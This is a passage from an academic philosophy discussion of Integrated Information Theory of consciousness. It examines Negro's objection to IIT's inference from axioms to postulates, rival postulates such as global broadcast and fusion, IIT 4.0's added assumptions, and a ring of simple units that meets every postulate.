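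*Axioms and postulates: Finding the right match through logical inference* (2022), Negro's commentary on the same article, argues that Merker and his co-authors failed to state what is wrong with the inference from axioms to postulates. Negro proposed a different version of the problem, which he thought could help researchers reconsider what IIT might contribute. In his longer paper, he claims that we lack the means to tell whether the inference behind the identity between consciousness and integrated information succeeds, and he says explicitly that he isn't calling the identity mistaken. If he is right, Merker and his co-authors also reached their conclusion too early, because we need to know what makes a postulate a good match for an axiom before we can say that IIT's postulates are bad matches.

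Other critics have focused on the mathematics. Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued in 2019 that Φ can take several different forms, and Jake Hanson and Sara Walker raised a related problem in 2021. Someone could accept all the axioms and postulates and still not know which formula to use, and the choice can change which system counts as more integrated. For example (not one of theirs), suppose that cutting system X lowers the probability of its next state from 1 to 0.5, while cutting system Y lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05. X loses more if we subtract the probabilities (0.5 against 0.45), but Y loses more if we use the logarithmic formula given earlier (about 1.66 bits against 1).

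Negro's problem would remain even if everyone agreed on how to measure irreducibility, because we would still need a reason to think that irreducibility, rather than global broadcast, explains the unity of experience. A proof that only one formula fits IIT's postulates would settle the dispute about Φ but would not affect Negro's argument.

A closer parallel is Adam Pautz's *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?* (2019), which also does not argue that IIT is false. Pautz lists basic questions about the theory and thinks there is no clear theory to evaluate until its supporters answer them. His complaint is about what IIT claims, while Negro's is about the reasons for believing it, but supporters could answer both by saying more. Negro suggests that they start with an assumption they already seem to make, that all fundamental physical properties are causal powers, and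 then asks whether this assumption is enough to rule out the rivals.

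## Whether added assumptions let the theory explain experience

Negro's suggested repair starts from pandispositionalism, the view that all fundamental properties are causal powers. An electron's charge, for example, would just be its power to repel other electrons, respond to magnets and so on. If the physical world consists only of such powers, a physical explanation of the unity of experience has to be about causes and effects. Supporters of IIT would then have fewer rival postulates to compare.

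### What pandispositionalism can exclude

Negro first considers the global-broadcast postulate. It describes information entering a shared module without mentioning causal powers, so IIT's postulate fits pandispositionalism better. But he notes that someone could restate broadcasting in causal terms. In the earlier example, saying that unit C combines information from units A and B could mean that C's next state depends on both. Supporters of IIT could still object that broadcasting belongs to biology or psychology, and that an explanation of experience should use the causal powers of the fundamental physical level. Negro replies that they have yet to argue for this.

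This argument is harder to make under the current version of IIT. Tononi and Boly allow the units of a complex to be "macro" units, such as neurons or groups of neurons, each made of many smaller parts. The right scale is the one at which the complex has the highest φ, and this need not be the fundamental level. Supporters could say that global modules are at the wrong scale by this standard. But φ measures irreducibility, and someone who favours the broadcast postulate doesn't accept that irreducibility is what matters, so supporters would be assuming the integration postulate in order to defend it.

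Negro then offers a second rival postulate, that any mechanism whose causes and effects fuse the powers of its parts contributes to consciousness. He takes the idea of fusion from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued in 1997 that some things combine into a new whole and stop existing as separate parts with their own powers. Fusion would explain why experience is unified, and because it is a claim about causal powers, assuming pandispositionalism doesn't rule it out. Negro concludes that supporters of IIT need further assumptions.

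### The assumptions that IIT now states

Proponents of IIT have since stated several added assumptions. Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023), in *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0’s Realist Idealism*, acknowledge that IIT 4.0 explains the logic of the step from axioms to postulates, which earlier versions left unclear. Albantakis and colleagues infer the postulates from the axioms together with realism, operational physicalism and atomism. Tononi and Boly add finitism and two principles for deciding what exists.

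| Assumption | What it means | Does it exclude either rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A world exists independently of your own experience | No |
| Operational physicalism (the "principle of being") | To exist physically is to have cause–effect power, which investigators can establish by observing and manipulating things | Only a version of broadcast that nobody can restate in causal terms |
| Atomism | A complete physical account starts from the smallest units that can take and make a difference | It excludes strong forms of fusion |
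| Finitism | The number of units is finite | No |
| Minimal existence | "Nothing exists more than the least it exists" | No |
| Maximal existence | "What exists is what exists the most" | Only if φ is the right measure of existence |

Albantakis and colleagues also say that a good explanation should cover many facts in a unified and precise way, be consistent with itself and with our overall understanding, be simpler than the alternatives, and make testable predictions. They call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation". Negro replies to Ellia and colleagues that their "good enough" explanation is still supposed to be unique, and the same reply applies to this wording.

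To judge whether an explanation is simpler than the alternatives, one has to examine them. The explanatory identity also makes it hard to accept several good explanations at once. Irreducibility and broadcast can imply opposite conclusions about whether the same system is conscious, so an experience can't be identical to both kinds of structure. A "good enough" explanation might satisfy someone who only wanted a useful model of consciousness, but supporters of strong IIT want more.

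The criteria could in principle rank the postulates, but they are not weighted against each other. IIT may do better on precision, because it has a formula and a detailed account of spatial experience. A broadcast theory may fit better with what psychologists know about attention and memory. As an example, Albantakis and colleagues say that the postulates should apply in the same way to whole systems and to their parts. This requirement helps them choose between versions of IIT's mathematics, but not between IIT's postulates and those of other theories.

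### Testing the assumptions against the rivals

Atomism does exclude some kinds of fusion. Two units might, at every step, either both turn on or both turn off, with equal probability. Each unit would be on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on a quarter of the time (½ × ½), but they are on together half the time. Describing the units one at a time misses this connection. Albantakis and colleagues assume that no such connections exist, and that conditional probabilities between the smallest units can in principle account for everything.

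Supporters might suggest that a hidden third unit coordinates the two. Hidden common causes often explain everyday correlations, but Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, point out that physicists can't explain the correlations between entangled electrons this way. Atomism is therefore a substantial claim about the world, and supporters need a reason to believe it, although the electron example doesn't show that fusion has anything to do with consciousness.

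A weaker kind of fusion is compatible with atomism. For example, a unit might turn on only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Neither input determines the result alone, but the table of probabilities still shows their joint effect. This version is close to IIT's own integration postulate, and Negro doesn't give a test for fusion that would show how much the two differ. In the stronger version, the parts lose all their separate powers, so it's unclear what could account for the many distinctions within an experience, which IIT explains with the causes and effects of subsets. Fusion is therefore a better rival to the integration postulate alone than to the whole set of postulates.

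Tononi and Boly use minimal existence to justify measuring a system's integration at its weakest link. The idea is plausible in simple cases: if you can cut a system in two and nothing changes, it seems wrong to call it one system, however closely its parts interact elsewhere. This justifies a score of zero when some cut changes nothing, but it doesn't justify a particular score in other cases. Suppose the possible cuts would lose 2, 2 and 0.2 bits. The weakest link gives a score of 0.2, while the average gives 1.4. Someone who used the average here could still agree that the score should be zero whenever some cut changes nothing.

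IIT's formula adjusts for how many connections a cut affects, so it doesn't always choose the cut that loses the least information either. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies a system where this adjustment matters. The system is a ring of 16 on/off units, and each unit turns on exactly when an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. When all the units are on, cutting one unit off from its inputs loses 1 bit. Cutting the ring into three arcs can lose 4 bits, but it affects many more possible connections (over 128, compared with 15), so the loss per connection is lower. Mayeux proves that the ring's φ is at least 4, although one of the cuts loses only 1 bit.

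The adjustment is sensible because isolating a single unit usually makes little difference to a system, and without a correction such cuts would dominate the results for large systems. But it is an additional choice, and it doesn't follow from the principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists. The principle also doesn't help to decide between irreducibility and broadcast, since it becomes relevant only once someone has decided to measure how much cutting a system changes it.

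The principle of maximal existence has a similar limitation. It selects the candidate that exists the most, but supporters of IIT then measure existence by φ. A defender of the broadcast postulate could adopt the same principle and measure existence by how widely a system shares information.

Applying the principle to φ also has an odd consequence, which Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2024) illustrate with three units in *Only consciousness truly exists?*. Units A and B together have a φ of 0.32, while A and C together have 0.28. The two pairs overlap, so only AB is conscious. Cea and colleagues then switch C on and connect it to itself. AC now has 0.30 and AB has 0.29, so AB stops being conscious, although they haven't changed A, B or the links between them. Supporters can reply that "intrinsic" means existing for oneself, not being independent of one's surroundings. Cea and colleagues accept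 that this reply is consistent. But according to IIT 4.0, C didn't truly exist before the change, and they ask how altering something that doesn't truly exist could end the existence of something that does.

### What supports the assumptions themselves

Realism is the best-supported assumption. Albantakis and colleagues point out that the alternative, on which only your own experience exists, explains and predicts nothing. The principle of being has a long history in philosophy, but Signorelli and colleagues argue that it adds something the axioms don't contain. The corresponding axiom is only that experience exists, and it doesn't include cause–effect power. Negro defends inference to the best explanation, which allows a conclusion to contain more than the evidence, but the extra content still needs a justification, and the axiom's self-evidence can't provide one.

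Signorelli and colleagues also find a conflict between the principle of being and pandispositionalism, the view that all properties, including those of experience, are causal powers. Tononi and his colleagues now define only physical existence in terms of causal power, because they think experience exists in a more basic way. If so, supporters of IIT 4.0 can't adopt Negro's repair in full. They could restrict it to physical properties and still require causal language in the postulates.

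IIT seems to assume finitism and atomism more because its mathematics requires them. Tononi and Boly say they need both assumptions to define minima and maxima. Barrett and colleagues object that the most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields that change in continuous time. Space and time might turn out to be discrete at extremely small scales, but IIT's supporters don't base their units on any such finding.

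Barrett and colleagues raise another difficulty for the idea that a table of probabilities captures everything about a physical system. The table gives the chance of each next state from the present state alone. At the scales typically used to model brains, the next state also depends on earlier states, so the table isn't uniquely defined. One of IIT's own criteria is being "consistent with our overall understanding of things", and the assumptions do not clearly meet it on these points.

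### Whether experiments could rank the postulates

In the symposium on The Brains Blog, Mørch proposed that the axioms and the experiments could support each other. Researchers can test the postulates where we already have ways to recognise consciousness. A postulate that passes provides some evidence that the matching axiom describes experience correctly. The axiom then gives researchers a further reason to apply the postulate to patients, machines and animals that they can't test in the same way.

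This doesn't break Negro's rule against vicious circles, because the experiments would provide separate evidence for the postulate, just as a film of the burglar would if a neighbour doubted your evidence from the footprint. The circle would become vicious if researchers used IIT to decide which people in the experiments were conscious. Mørch avoids this by limiting the tests to cases where we can tell who is conscious without a theory.

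But the proposal only helps if the experiments favour one postulate over another. A normal human brain may have both an irreducible cause–effect structure and widespread broadcasting. Experiments on people might then support both postulates, and so would the unity of experience. We would have no more reason to apply one than the other to an octopus. Mørch also allowed that the step from axioms to postulates may depend on uncertain extra premises.

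Some experiments could do better. Barrett and colleagues describe plans by a research collaboration called INTREPID to compare neurons that are merely silent with neurons that researchers have prevented from firing. Under IIT, preventing a neuron from firing changes the cause–effect structure, so experience could change even if the activity stays the same. On a simple broadcast view, experience should not change, because a silent neuron sends nothing in either case. A clear change in experience would therefore favour IIT's postulates over that view. It would be weaker evidence for them over fusion, which is also about causal powers. Barrett and colleagues add that the comparison is only approximate, because real neurons always have some background activity.

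Researchers would still have to find out whether the participants' experience had changed, most likely by asking them. The participants' reports might reflect changes in memory or judgement instead, which is the problem IIT's starting point was supposed to avoid. Using experiments to choose the postulates is legitimate, but supporters who do so give up IIT's claimed advantage over theories that start from experiments.

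### A ring that meets every postulate

Mayeux's ring also shows what can happen when we compare the postulates with background knowledge. Mayeux proved, with every step checked by computer, that the ring is a complex in all its states if it has at least eight units and the number isn't a multiple of three. When all N units are on, Mayeux also gives a lower bound for Φ, where k is N²/8 rounded down:

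Φ ≥ (2^k × 2^(−N)) ÷ 2N − 1

For 16 units, k is 32, so the bound is 2^16 ÷ 32 − 1 = 2,047. For 20 units, it is more than 26 million. The numbers grow quickly because every run of three or more neighbouring units has its own causes and effects. In the ring of 16, at least 49 of these runs include any given unit, and every group of two or more of them adds a relation to the structure.

The proof helps IIT by giving evidence that its postulates are consistent with each other, since nobody had previously proved that any system meets all of them, including exclusion. But Albantakis and colleagues hold that meeting the postulates is sufficient for consciousness, so they would have to say that a ring of 16 very simple units is conscious. When all the units are on, they also stay on forever, because three is an odd number.

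Most people would find this hard to believe. Mayeux takes no position on it, and IIT's supporters can reply that intuitions about unfamiliar systems are poor evidence. They can also note that the units in the proof have no smaller parts. An electronic version would consist of transistors and wires, and IIT might have different implications for those. Barrett and colleagues suggest a further reply. They argue that a grid of inactive logic gates would have a high Φ but only an empty, unchanging experience, so we shouldn't equate a high Φ with a lot of consciousness. The ring's experience would presumably never change either.

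These replies make the result less alarming, but they don't show that the postulates fit our background knowledge. The ring has no global module, so the broadcast postulate fits the common belief that the ring isn't conscious. If that belief counts as background knowledge, it favours the rival. Otherwise, supporters of IIT need to explain which beliefs count and why.

### What this means for the explanatory identity

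Supporters of IIT treat Φ as a measure of consciousness because they derived it from experience. Unless they can show that experience supports their postulates over the alternatives, the explanatory identity remains a conjecture. It may be true, and researchers can still test its predictions about how space feels, but supporters can't cite its origin in experience as a reason to believe it over its competitors.

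Negro concludes that until supporters solve the problem, IIT's explanatory power is "on par" with that of theories that start from experiments. This seems right about the fit between theory and data, the issue he discusses, but it isn't a complete comparison. Barrett and colleagues credit IIT with accounts of spatial experience and the flow of time that no other major theory has developed, but also argue that Φ is not well defined for real brains.

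Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether anyone can repair the mathematics. Even if someone does, they say, it will still be hard to prove that the resulting procedure is the only one consistent with the axioms. The assumptions that IIT now states might help with such a proof, but then the result would be only as secure as those assumptions. Tononi and Boly claim that present-day computers would not have our experiences even if they did everything we do. That claim is also only as secure as IIT's assumptions, since it rests on the same postulates.

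It is also unclear what kind of explanation the identity could provide. Cea and colleagues (2023) interpret IIT 4.0 as a form of idealism, on which only conscious experiences truly exist and physical things are constructs we use to make predictions. This is hard to reconcile with realism, which the theory also assumes. They reject three ways of removing the tension and propose a fourth, on which the world beyond your experience consists of other experiences.

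In their 2024 paper, Cea and colleagues argue that a unit with no parts can't pass IIT's test of integration, because there is nothing to cut. The smallest units, from which atomism starts, would then not truly exist. This would make it difficult for supporters to say that a rock is a collection of tiny conscious units.

Signorelli and colleagues think that this idealism reverses the usual direction of explanation. When chemists explain water as H₂O, the molecules are more fundamental than the clear liquid we already knew about. In IIT, experience is fundamental, and the cause–effect structure meant to explain it only describes it from outside. Tononi and his colleagues could answer that consciousness is a special case and that a description can be illuminating without being more fundamental. A description of causes and effects that matched every feature of an experience would tell us a great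 deal. But we can explain a footprint by identifying the burglar who made it, whereas on this view a cause–effect structure doesn't make an experience. Supporters would have to say what makes their description an explanation, and why a description in terms of broadcast or fusion wouldn't be one too.
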